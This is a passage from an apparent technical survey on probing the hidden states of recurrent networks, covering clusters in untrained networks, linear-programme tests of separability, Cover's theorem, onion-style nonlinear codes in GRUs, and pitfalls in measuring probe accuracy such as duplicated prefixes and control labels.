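| 00 | 0 to 0.16 | 000, at 0.032 | 100, at 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.24 to 0.40 | 110, at 0.368 | 010, at 0.272 |
| 01 | 0.60 to 0.76 | 101, at 0.728 | 001, at 0.632 |
| 11 | 0.84 to 1 | 011, at 0.872 | 111, at 0.968 |

A plot of these states shows two groups separated by a gap, each made of two smaller groups, and so on at every scale. K-means with two or four centres can find these groups exactly. They are not a nice clustering in the strict sense of the previous section, because the gaps are narrower than the groups, but any weight below 1/3 on the past would make them a perfect clustering.

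The clusters do not separate strings by parity. Among all strings of a given length of three or more, every cluster in the table contains equally many Even and Odd strings, so its ambiguity (the entropy of the state labels inside it, on a scale from 0 to 1) is 1. A linear probe does hardly better. If all strings of length n are sorted by h, any two that differ only in their first symbol are adjacent and have opposite parity. The order is therefore a series of pairs, each with one Even and one Odd string, so the numbers of Even and Odd strings on either side of any threshold differ by at most one. The best threshold correctly labels only one string more than half, which is 513 out of 1,024 for strings of length ten.

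For other languages, the same clusters would look like the result of successful training. The minimal automaton for strings that end in 1 has two states, which match the two main groups exactly. For strings without three consecutive zeros, the last two symbols distinguish the three accepting states. Finding these states in separate clusters would therefore not show that training had separated them. Parity is a better test because its state depends equally on every symbol, including the earliest.

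Hidden states can also have gaps that reflect a grammar but come entirely from the analyst's choice of input strings. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003), Tiňo and Hammer proved that when untrained networks with small weights read strings generated by a finite automaton, their hidden states form fractal clusters, which repeat at ever finer scales. They also proved that the entropy of the source limits how fast the number of clusters grows as the scale shrinks. In the one-unit example, if the source never produces two ones in a row, the range from 0.84 to 1 is empty, and three groups remain at that scale instead of four. Grouping strings by their last ten symbols gives 144 groups instead of 1,024.

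### What untrained networks can and cannot do

Tiňo and colleagues credit Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland with the first report of clusters before training. John Kolen argued in 1994 that such clusters undermine the view that clusters are abstract states a network has learned. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who applied discriminant analysis to networks trained on recursive languages, also found useful structure before training. They named this "architectural bias" but did not explain it.

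The output of a definite memory machine depends only on the last L symbols, for some fixed L. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved that small weights and a squashing function such as the sigmoid make the update contractive, and that a definite memory machine can approximate any contractive network to any accuracy on strings of any length. They also proved the converse, that contractive networks can simulate every definite memory machine.

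The distance bound implies that if the readout changes by at most κ per unit of distance between hidden states, the last L symbols fix the output to within κ C^L D. This error is at most ε when C^L ≤ ε/(κD). In the one-unit example, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, six symbols are enough.

A contractive network with a linear readout cannot keep its Odd scores above some fixed positive value and its Even scores below the corresponding negative value at every string length. A 1 followed by k zeros and a string of k + 1 zeros have different parities but share their last k symbols, so their readout scores differ by at most κ C^k D, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, reach the more general conclusion that stable recurrent networks cannot have long-term memory and that feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent state, can approximate them well.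 By contrast, van Rossem and Saxe tested a trained parity network on strings of up to 10,000 symbols and found that its error still went to zero. Contraction cannot account for that, so training must have changed how the network updates its state.

To measure how much a network learns beyond its initial bias, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková turned its hidden states into predictors. They ran the network over a training sequence, grouped its hidden states into at most 300 clusters with k-means, and counted which symbols followed the states in each cluster. To predict the next symbol in a test sequence, they updated the network, found the cluster centre nearest the new hidden state and used that cluster's counts. This method doesn't use the network's own readout, so it also works with untrained networks. In an untrained network the recurrent weights stay random, and only the cluster centres and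 counts are learned from data.

They compared these predictors with variable-length Markov models, which use a longer stretch of recent symbols only where it helps. The clusters of a contractive network are similar because k-means puts more centres where hidden states are dense. The states in dense regions come from many strings that share a long ending, so the clusters there correspond to longer stretches of recent symbols.

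One test used 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols, with the last 2,000 held out. The other used an artificial language in which each string is built by placing 1…3 or 2…4 around a shorter string. The second half of each string mirrors the first, so the best possible prediction requires unlimited memory. Each predictor's score is the average negative logarithm, in base 4, of the probability it gave to the next symbol. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives all four symbols equal probability scores 1. Network results are averages over ten runs with 16 hidden units.

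| Predictor | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, the untrained networks' clusters improved on uniform guessing by about 97% as much as full training did. The researchers chose the training settings that gave the trained networks their best results, so the comparison does not understate the benefit of training. On the recursive language, training closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters' score and the lowest possible score, which they calculated as 0.477.

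Tiňo and colleagues conclude that analysts should compare a trained network with variable-length Markov models and with clusters from the same network before training. A fixed-length Markov model is a weaker baseline, and a uniform guess is weaker still. The size of an extracted automaton cannot replace these baselines. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted automata from a 100-unit parity network throughout training. The automaton was small at the start too, because the random weights were small, but its outputs were random.

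### A hidden state can contain the whole input

Contraction makes old symbols matter less, but it does not necessarily erase them. The one-unit example keeps a complete record of its input, and a simple procedure recovers it. If h is above 0.5, the last symbol was 1, and if h is below 0.5, it was 0. Subtracting 0.6 times that symbol and dividing by 0.4 gives the previous state. Starting from h = 0.728, for example, the last symbol is 1 and the previous state is (0.728 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.32. The symbol before is therefore 0, and the state before that is 0.8. That gives another 1 and then 0.5, which is the starting value, so the string was 101. (If the unit started at 0 instead, zeros at the beginning of a string would leave no trace.)

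A probe that has recovered the string can compute anything computable from it. For example, it can report the parity of the ones with 100% accuracy, or whether the length is prime. The unit computes neither, since it only stores symbols in ever smaller digits. A sufficiently powerful probe can therefore succeed on almost any label, and its success does not show that the network uses the label or has even computed it.

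In practice, numerical precision limits this. Two strings of length n that differ only in their first symbol produce states 0.6 × 0.4^(n−1) apart. For states near 1, this difference falls below the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers after about 18 symbols, and below that of 64-bit numbers after about 40. With noise or a limited probe, even fewer past symbols can be recovered from the state.

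Reading parity from one unit requires a nonlinear probe, but a linear probe can be enough when there are many units. Reservoir computing relies on this. In this method, a large recurrent network, called the reservoir, keeps its fixed random weights, and only the readout is trained. In Herbert Jaeger's version, the echo state network, the readout is usually linear, so ordinary linear regression can train it. Wolfgang Maass proposed a related design, the liquid state machine, which usually consists of spiking neurons in continuous time.

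Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén explain why a linear readout can be enough. An alphabet of A symbols gives A^L strings of length L. If a random network has at least that many units and a suitable nonlinearity, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the hidden states of these strings are almost surely linearly independent. Every labeling of them is then linearly separable, as with the points in general position in the previous section. For parity on binary strings of length ten, 1,024 random units are enough.

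This result describes what some linear readout could do in exact arithmetic. In a contractive reservoir, the differences due to early symbols are tiny, so the readout may need enormous weights to detect them, and a probe that penalises large weights may not find that readout. But the result means that linear separability in a wide network can come from the number of dimensions alone. Analysts therefore often fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network before drawing conclusions from the probe's accuracy on the trained one.

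The terms in this literature can obscure the difference between fading and erasure. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the past*, note that researchers often use "echo states", "state forgetting", "input forgetting" and "fading memory" interchangeably. A network has the echo state property if its input history alone determines its hidden state, so the starting value no longer matters once the history is long enough. The one-unit example has this property, and its memory fades because symbols influence h less as they get older, but in exact arithmetic h still retains all of them.

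A network can also discard information permanently. In the first section's parity network, the strings "1" and "10" lead to the same hidden state, (1, 0), so no probe can recover the last symbol from it. This cannot happen in the one-unit example, where every string has its own state. If a trained network's hidden states no longer distinguish strings that the untrained network's states distinguished, that loss is an effect of training that neither the readout nor the initial weights guaranteed.

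## Testing whether states are linearly separable

An analyst can solve a linear program to test whether a sample of labeled hidden states is linearly separable. The result is harder to interpret, because almost any labeling is separable in a space with enough dimensions, and a boundary that separates the sample may fail on longer strings.

### Separability as a linear programme

A linear programme is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually at the lowest value of some linear cost. Here the unknowns are the weights w_j and the constant b_j of one affine score for each label. For every sampled hidden state h with label i, and every other label j, the programme contains the inequality

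(w_i − w_j)·h + b_i − b_j ≥ 1

The objective function can be set to zero, because the test only checks whether a solution exists. The labels are linearly separable on this sample if and only if one does.

Separability requires only that the left side be positive, but solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so the constraint requires it to be at least 1. This does not change the result of the test. If some set of scores gives the right label a lead at every sampled state, the smallest lead is a positive number m, and dividing all the scores by m makes every lead at least 1.

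With N states, K labels and d dimensions, the linear programme has N(K − 1) inequalities and K(d + 1) unknowns. For 10,000 states, 5 labels and 100 dimensions, that is 40,000 inequalities in 505 unknowns, which standard software can handle. Before running it, the analyst should check for identical states with different labels, since one such pair rules out separability, and then remove duplicates. Because solvers tolerate tiny violations of the inequalities, the analyst should also recompute the scores from the solution and check every state.

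If there is no solution, some of the inequalities add up to a contradiction, and a solver can report which. The delayed parity network from the previous section gives a small example. Let f be the score for Even minus the score for Odd. The four strings in its table require

- f ≥ 1 after the empty string and after "11"
- −f ≥ 1 after "1" and after "10"

The two Even states have the same midpoint as the two Odd states, so the left sides add up to 0, while the right sides add up to 4. Since 0 ≥ 4 is false, the states cannot be linearly separated. By Kirchberger's theorem, when states with two labels in d dimensions are not separable, d + 2 of them are always enough to prove it. In 100 dimensions, the analyst therefore needs to examine at most 102 strings to see why separation failed.

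The analyst can also let each inequality fall short by some amount and minimise the total shortfall. This helps identify the states that prevent separation, but it does not minimise the number of classification errors, which is a much harder problem.

### Why a fitted classifier can miss the boundary

Many analysts fit a standard linear classifier and check whether it makes any errors. If it makes none, the states are separable. Errors do not prove that the states are inseparable, though, because these methods are not designed to reach zero errors.

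The strip of 20 states from the second section, whose labels change from A to B at 0.3, shows how they go wrong. Any boundary between 0.25 and 0.35 separates the labels.

Linear discriminant analysis assumes that each label's states are normally distributed, with the same spread for every label. It places the boundary using the means, the shared spread and the number of states per label. The means here are −0.35 and 0.65, with a midpoint of 0.15. Because A has 13 states and B has 7, the method moves the boundary towards B, to about 0.22. The A state at 0.25 is above this boundary, so the method labels it B.

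Logistic regression can err in the other direction when it penalises large weights too strongly. Its loss keeps falling as the correct label's score rises relative to the other label's, so on separable states the weights could grow without limit. Most software adds the penalty to prevent this. With a penalty of w²/2 added to the summed loss, the fitted score for B is about 2.0h − 0.81. This puts the boundary at h = 0.40, so the method labels the B state at h = 0.35 as A. With a penalty one tenth as large, it labels all 20 states correctly.

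Muškardin and colleagues used these two methods, so their best count, 1,235 separable networks out of 1,350, is a lower bound. A linear programme could show whether the states of the remaining networks are separable too.

### How many labelings are separable

A positive result is informative only if the test could have failed. Suppose N hidden states in d dimensions are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. There are 2^N ways to give each state one of two labels, and the number of linearly separable ones is

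L(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and is 0 if i is larger than n.

The formula is usually named after Thomas Cover, who proved a version of it in a report for the US Air Force, but the underlying geometry is older. Cover and Efron trace it to Jakob Steiner, who proved the cases of two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who generalised it. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, count boundaries through the origin. The sum above allows the score a constant term, which adds one adjustable number, so it runs to d and theirs to d − 1.

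The proof adds one state at a time. Take a separable labeling of N states and add a new state. At least one label for the new state keeps the labeling separable. Both labels do so exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new state, because a tiny shift then puts the state on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for L(N, d−1) labelings. Therefore

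L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1)

Repeated use of this rule gives the formula, starting from L(1, d) = 2 and L(N, 0) = 2.

For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labelings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the two exceptions give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair, which is the exclusive-or arrangement. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the exceptions give that point a different label from the other three.

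When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term that is not zero, so it equals 2^(N−1) and all 2^N labelings are separable. When N is 2(d + 1), the sum includes exactly half of the terms, and by symmetry half of the total, so half of all labelings are separable. Cover therefore credits a linear classifier with a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. The change from nearly all to nearly none becomes relatively sharper as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions it looks like this:

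| States in general position | Share of labelings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 101 | 100% |
| 180 | about 95% |
| 202 | 50% |
| 230 | about 3% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10^2768 |

Perfect separation of 150 states in 100 dimensions is therefore not useful as evidence, whereas a random labeling of 10,000 such states has practically no chance of being separable. The formula covers two labels, but it also gives an upper bound when there are more. Every pair of labels must then be separable, so the share of separable labelings can't exceed the share for the two most common labels alone.

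### Why the count can mislead

The last row of the table assumes 10,000 separately placed states and a random labeling. Hidden states rarely satisfy either assumption.

The hidden states often repeat, or nearly repeat. The two-unit parity network from the first section has only three hidden states, however many strings the analyst runs. A trained network might put 10,000 different states into 60 tight groups, with one label in each. If the centres of the groups are in general position in 100 dimensions and the groups are tight enough, the states are certain to be linearly separable, whichever label each group has. The relevant number of points is then 60 rather than 10,000.

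The states may also occupy fewer dimensions than the network has units. If they all lie in a flat ten-dimensional part of the space, d is 10 even though the network has 100 units. If some of the states lie on a line, even fewer labelings are separable. For example, three points in the plane have 8 separable labelings if they form a triangle but only 6 if they lie on a line.

The most serious problem is that the labels are not random. Each string determines both its hidden state and its label, so the states can be linearly separable by label without any training. In the one-unit network from the previous section, for example, a threshold at 0.5 separates the strings that end in 1 from the rest. Only 2N labelings of N points on a line are separable, so a random labeling of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten would have about a 1 in 10^305 chance of being separable.

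Cover's count rules out only the possibility that a random labeling happened to be separable. Cover left out what he called "bunching according to category". Ruling out the effects of the architecture still requires comparing the trained network with an untrained copy.

### From the sample to other strings

A feasible programme proves separability for the states in it. Longer strings can produce states in new places, and the one-unit network shows how quickly this can matter. Label each string by whether it contains a 1, and start with the strings of one or two symbols:

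| Contains a 1? | Strings and hidden states |
|---|---|
| No | 00 at 0.08, 0 at 0.2 |
| Yes | 10 at 0.32, 01 at 0.68, 1 at 0.8, 11 at 0.92 |

Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.32 separates the labels. But with one extra symbol, the string "100" leads to 0.128, which lies between the two states labeled "no", so no single threshold can separate the labels.

An analyst should therefore test the fitted scores on new strings, including longer ones, and then solve the programme again with the new states added. If the old scores misclassify some new states but the larger programme has a solution, the first sample did not constrain the boundary enough. If the larger programme has no solution, the labels are not linearly separable on the combined set of strings.

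Cover calculated the probability that a new state is ambiguous, meaning that some boundaries separating the labeled sample put it on one side and some on the other. If the states are in general position and all separable labelings are equally likely, the probability is L(N, d−1)/L(N, d), where L(N, d) is the number of linearly separable labelings of N states in d dimensions. In 100 dimensions, this probability is about 89% with 202 states, 11% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Even if all separating boundaries give a new state the same label, that label may be wrong.

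The margin gives a more direct guarantee. For two labels and a separating score f(h) = w·h + b, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest sampled state, which is the smallest value of |f(h)|/‖w‖. Minimising ‖w‖² subject to the same inequalities gives the boundary with the largest margin. That margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two labels' sampled states.

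A new state always falls on the same side of the boundary as a sampled state if the distance between them is smaller than the margin. In the one-unit network, strings that end in 0 lead to states of at most 0.4 and strings that end in 1 to states of at least 0.6, so the threshold 0.5 has a margin of at least 0.1 for non-empty strings of any length. A new state can be within the margin of a sampled state and still have a different label. For "contains a 1", the largest margin on the six short strings is 0.06. The state for "100" is only 0.048 from the state for "00", so it falls on the "no" side although the string contains a 1.

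Contraction can extend this guarantee to untested strings. In the 16-unit untrained networks described earlier, strings that share their last ten symbols typically lead to states less than 0.02 apart. If the sample covers every ten-symbol ending and the margin is above 0.02, every longer string falls on the same side as the sampled string with its ending. If the last ten symbols also determine the label, the boundary then classifies all strings correctly.

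Like clusters, margins depend on the scale and coordinates of the hidden states. Dividing the margin by the largest distance of any state from the mean removes the effect of overall scale, but rescaling a single unit's activations can still change the ratio. Reporting the margin with the distances between new states and their nearest sampled neighbours is more useful.

### Finding out why separation failed

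If the linear programme has no solution, the network may have made an error in tracking the automaton, so that its hidden state belongs with those of a different label. To check this, the analyst can take the strings whose constraints conflict, add continuations that distinguish the automaton states, and see whether the network's answers are correct. For regular languages, Muškardin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.802 between a network's task accuracy and the ambiguity of its clusters, so less accurate networks tended to mix the labels more.

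A probe can also fail on a network that classifies correctly if the labels are finer than the task requires. Suppose the analyst labels the states of the two-unit parity network by the number of ones modulo four. The strings "1" and "111" then have different labels but the same hidden state, (1, 0), so no probe can tell them apart. Merging equivalent labels solves the problem. Muškardin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Michalenko and others, who found linear decoders for automaton states in Elman networks but sometimes had to group several states.

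Sometimes the labels are no finer than the network's own distinctions but divide the states differently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a non-recurrent transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of its ownership and whose turn it is, so a network can represent ownership and turn linearly without representing colour linearly.

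These explanations do not cover every failure. Muškardin and colleagues also trained 600 networks on context-free languages, which require an automaton with an unbounded stack as extra memory. Logistic regression separated the automaton's locations perfectly in only 43 of them. Each location covers many possible stacks, but adding detail about the stack to the labels did not help. Separation was perfect in 30 networks when the labels included the stack's length, and in 35 when they included its top symbol. The networks' errors do not explain the result either, since task accuracy had almost no correlation with ambiguity (−0.012).

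The remaining possibility is that the hidden state contains the information in a form that no linear boundary can separate. The clearest example in recurrent networks comes from a memory task.

### Storing position as magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a marker, the GRU had to output the same tokens in order, receiving each output as its next input. The experiments used a million training sequences, 5,000 different test sequences, and six hidden sizes from 48 to 1,024 units, with five runs per size.

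The researchers wanted to know how the hidden state at the end of the input stores the tokens. Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions that stores the token at that position. This followed the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Their second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace.

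To test these hypotheses, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions or pairs. They then replaced some coordinates with those from another sequence and let the unchanged GRU produce its output. The intervention counted as successful only if the whole output matched the expected sequence. It almost never succeeded in GRUs with 48 or 64 units, even though these networks solved the task.

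The GRU's update gates explained the result. In the largest GRU, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, which reserved separate coordinates for each token. In the GRU with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, so the network stored each token in the same coordinates at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers called this an "onion representation" because the tokens lie in layers of different magnitude.

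A one-dimensional version shows how such a code works. Let token a be +1 and token b be −1, and multiply each position by 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence a, b, b becomes

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

The sum is positive, so the first token is a. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, which is negative, so the second token is b. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also b. If the factor is below 0.5, the later terms together are always smaller than the current one, so the method works for sequences of any length in exact arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with a factor of 0.4 and vectors in place of +1 and −1, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

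In this code, a threshold at 0 separates the sequences by their first token, but no threshold separates them by their second. For sequences of three tokens, sorting the eight sums in increasing order gives the second tokens b, b, a, a, b, b, a, a. The decoder can read the second token only after removing the first, which the GRU does when it receives its own output as input.

The researchers tested the idea with an edit and a probe. The edit replaces one token by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. The probe finds the largest token, subtracts it at the right scale, and repeats. For comparison, they also trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to decode the whole sequence at once. The table gives the share of sequences that were completely right:

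| GRU units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replace the subspace of a position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
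| Replace the subspaces of token pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The GRUs with 512 and 1,024 units therefore have a linear subspace for each position, and the GRU with 256 units has subspaces for pairs. With 48 or 64 units, only the onion methods work. The edit's success rate fell to 21% when the scale parameters were held fixed, which prevented it from learning how magnitude decays.

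The onion edit also works in the large GRUs, so its success alone does not show which code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the large GRUs' gates, which also close in order. The evidence for a nonlinear code in the small GRUs is that the linear methods fail there and the onion methods succeed.

A linear code fits in 64 units, even though thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations (the paper says 300). The size of the small GRUs therefore does not explain why the linear methods failed on them. The researchers showed this by training GRUs that received a blank symbol instead of their own outputs while repeating the sequence. With 64 units, these GRUs solved the task perfectly, the linear probe reached 0.89, and replacing the subspaces of token pairs worked in 95% of cases, so the linear tests can detect a linear code in networks of this size.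 The GRUs that received their own outputs learned a different code because they could remove one token at a time from the hidden state.

The linear probe's accuracy of 0.01 is for whole sequences, so it does not show that every position is inseparable. In the toy code, only the first token is separable. Running a linear programme for each position would show where separability ends in the trained GRUs. The code suits only tasks that recall items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether it arises in LSTMs or in more realistic tasks.

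Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied both questions with a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words. They trained it on the 30,000 most frequent words, written as phonemes (speech sounds). Each phoneme changed the full state less at later positions, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of the change for the same phoneme also turned, and the directions at distant positions were close to perpendicular. They called this shrinking and turning a "spiral".

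They compared edits based on each account. When the edit had to turn a real word into an invented one, the spiral edit succeeded in 72% of cases and the onion edit in 63%. Replacing a separate subspace for each position never succeeded. Adding the rotation raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 when the scale had to shrink steadily, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.62 when added to the original onion formula.

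These results come from a single trained network, so they do not show how common the spiral is, but they suggest how the small and large GRUs might be related. If the direction for each token turned far enough between positions, every position would have its own directions and the code would become linear. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle of this turn grows towards a right angle as networks get larger.

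## Measuring and reading classification accuracy

Most probes make some errors, so probing experiments usually report accuracy as a percentage. That accuracy depends on the network, but also on the label frequencies, the choice of strings, the type of probe, the penalty on its weights, and how the analyst splits the hidden states into training and test sets. Changing any of these other factors can shift the accuracy by tens of percentage points for the same network.

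### Label frequencies

The minimal automaton for the language of strings made only of ones has two states. It starts in All-ones, the accepting state, and moves permanently to Broken at the first zero. After t symbols of a uniformly random binary string, it is still in All-ones with probability 1/2^t. These probabilities add up to 0.999 over the first ten symbols, so on average the automaton spends about one of the ten steps in All-ones and the other nine in Broken.

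Running all 1,024 strings of length ten gives 10,240 hidden states, of which 9,217 are labeled Broken. A probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers "Broken" is therefore right 90.0% of the time. On strings of length 100, it would be right 99%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. The analyst computes the share of correct answers separately for each label and averages the shares, so a constant guess scores 50% with two labels and 1/K with K labels. A confusion table, which counts how often the probe gives each answer for each true label, also shows where the errors are. Suppose a probe recognises runs of up to three ones and calls everything else Broken:

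| True label | Probe answers All-ones | Probe answers Broken |
|---|---|---|
| All-ones | 896 | 127 |
| Broken | 0 | 9,217 |

The probe's accuracy is 98.8% and its balanced accuracy is 93.8%. Both figures overstate its performance because the 1,023 All-ones states come from only ten different strings, and the string "1" alone accounts for 512 of them. If each different string counts once, the probe correctly classifies three of the ten All-ones strings, and its balanced accuracy falls to 65%.

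A constant guess can also be too weak a baseline. For the language without three consecutive zeros, always answering "rejecting state" is right for 50.8% of the strings of length ten. Guessing the most common state for each last symbol is right for 54.3%, and using the last two symbols raises this to 59.0%. Even untrained networks store recent symbols, so a probe has to beat these guesses before its accuracy is evidence that the network represents the automaton.

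### Copies in the test set

A recurrent network's hidden state depends only on the symbols it has read, so two strings with the same first five symbols produce the same hidden states through the fifth symbol. Binary strings have only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 prefixes of length 0 to 5. In a sample of 2,000 random strings of length ten, 12,000 of the 22,000 hidden states come from these short prefixes, but they include only 63 different vectors.

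Suppose the analyst now puts a random 80% of the hidden states in the training set. About 98% of the test states then have an exact copy there, including almost all of those from short prefixes and many from longer ones. Even if each prefix were randomly assigned one of two labels, a probe that memorised the training set and guessed on the remaining test states would score about 99%.

The analyst has to list the distinct prefixes and assign each one, with all its copies, to either the training set or the test set. Assigning whole strings instead can put the same prefix in both sets, because different strings share prefixes. A stricter split is by length, for example training the probe on prefixes of up to ten symbols and testing it on longer ones. In a contractive network, strings with the same ending have nearly identical hidden states, so the analyst should also try holding out some endings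 entirely.

The analyst should split the data into training and test sets by prefix, not by vector. The two-unit parity network from the first section has only three hidden states, so every test state will match a training state however the analyst splits the strings. These matches occur because the network maps different strings to the same vector, so a probe that benefits from them is detecting something the network does.

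Repetition is common in language data too. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 probing datasets. In one dataset for part-of-speech tagging, 98% of the test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. The share was above 85% in four others.

### Random control labels

Even with a clean split, a probe may learn the labels from something other than the property of interest. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could identify the word and output its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can predict these control labels on new sentences only by recognising words and memorising their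 tags. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels.

They tested it on ELMo, a language model built from layers of LSTMs that read in both directions. These are the results for its first layer, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
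| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe are equally accurate on the real labels, but the nonlinear one can memorise almost any tagging of the vocabulary. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, mostly did not raise it, although it was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

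Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read there.

To use control labels with automata, the analyst must choose a substitute for the word. If every prefix gets its own random label and the data are split by prefix, no probe can predict the test labels better than chance. The substitute must therefore be something that recurs on both sides of the split, such as the last few symbols or the position in the string. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. It trained probes on two transformer language models to predict which hidden states would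 succeed when patched into the model, and states at early positions succeeded more often than those at late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Position also matters in the all-ones language, where half of the strings are still in All-ones after one symbol but only one in 1,024 after ten.

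A control built on endings can give an accurate probe low selectivity, because the control accuracy is also high when the hidden state contains those endings. The hidden state of the one-unit network with weight 0.4, for example, contains the last two symbols. Two labels can be assigned to the four two-symbol endings in 16 ways. A threshold reproduces eight of these labelings perfectly and reaches 75% on the other eight, so the average control accuracy is 87.5%. A probe for "ends in 1" is always right on this network, but its selectivity is only 12.5 points.

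*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection from an experiment with language models. Its prompting probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, yet the paper's other tests indicated that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random labeling. Low selectivity may therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the information behind the random tags is easy to read from the representation.

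### Untrained networks

Control labels test the probe, while fitting the same probe to an untrained network of the same design shows what training contributed. Zhang and Bowman (2018) made this comparison for LSTMs in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, using two labelings of English words: 45 parts of speech, and 1,327 "supertags" that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of nonlinear probes on the first LSTM layer for different shares of the probe's training data. The trained network is a pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. The last row for each labeling gives the accuracy of guessing each word's most frequent label.

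| Labels | Method | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Trained | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| | Untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| | Word's usual label | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertag | Trained | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| | Untrained | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| | Word's usual label | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network appears to add only about 3 points of accuracy for parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it adds about 20, and the untrained network does worse than the simple guess. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network memorise combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. A trained network can therefore score lower than an untrained one because training discarded details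 the network did not need.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared two well-known sentence encoders with random ones on ten classification and similarity tasks. All the encoders used pre-trained word vectors, so the random ones were random only in how they combined the words. InferSent, which learned from labeled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which learned to predict neighbouring sentences, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors.

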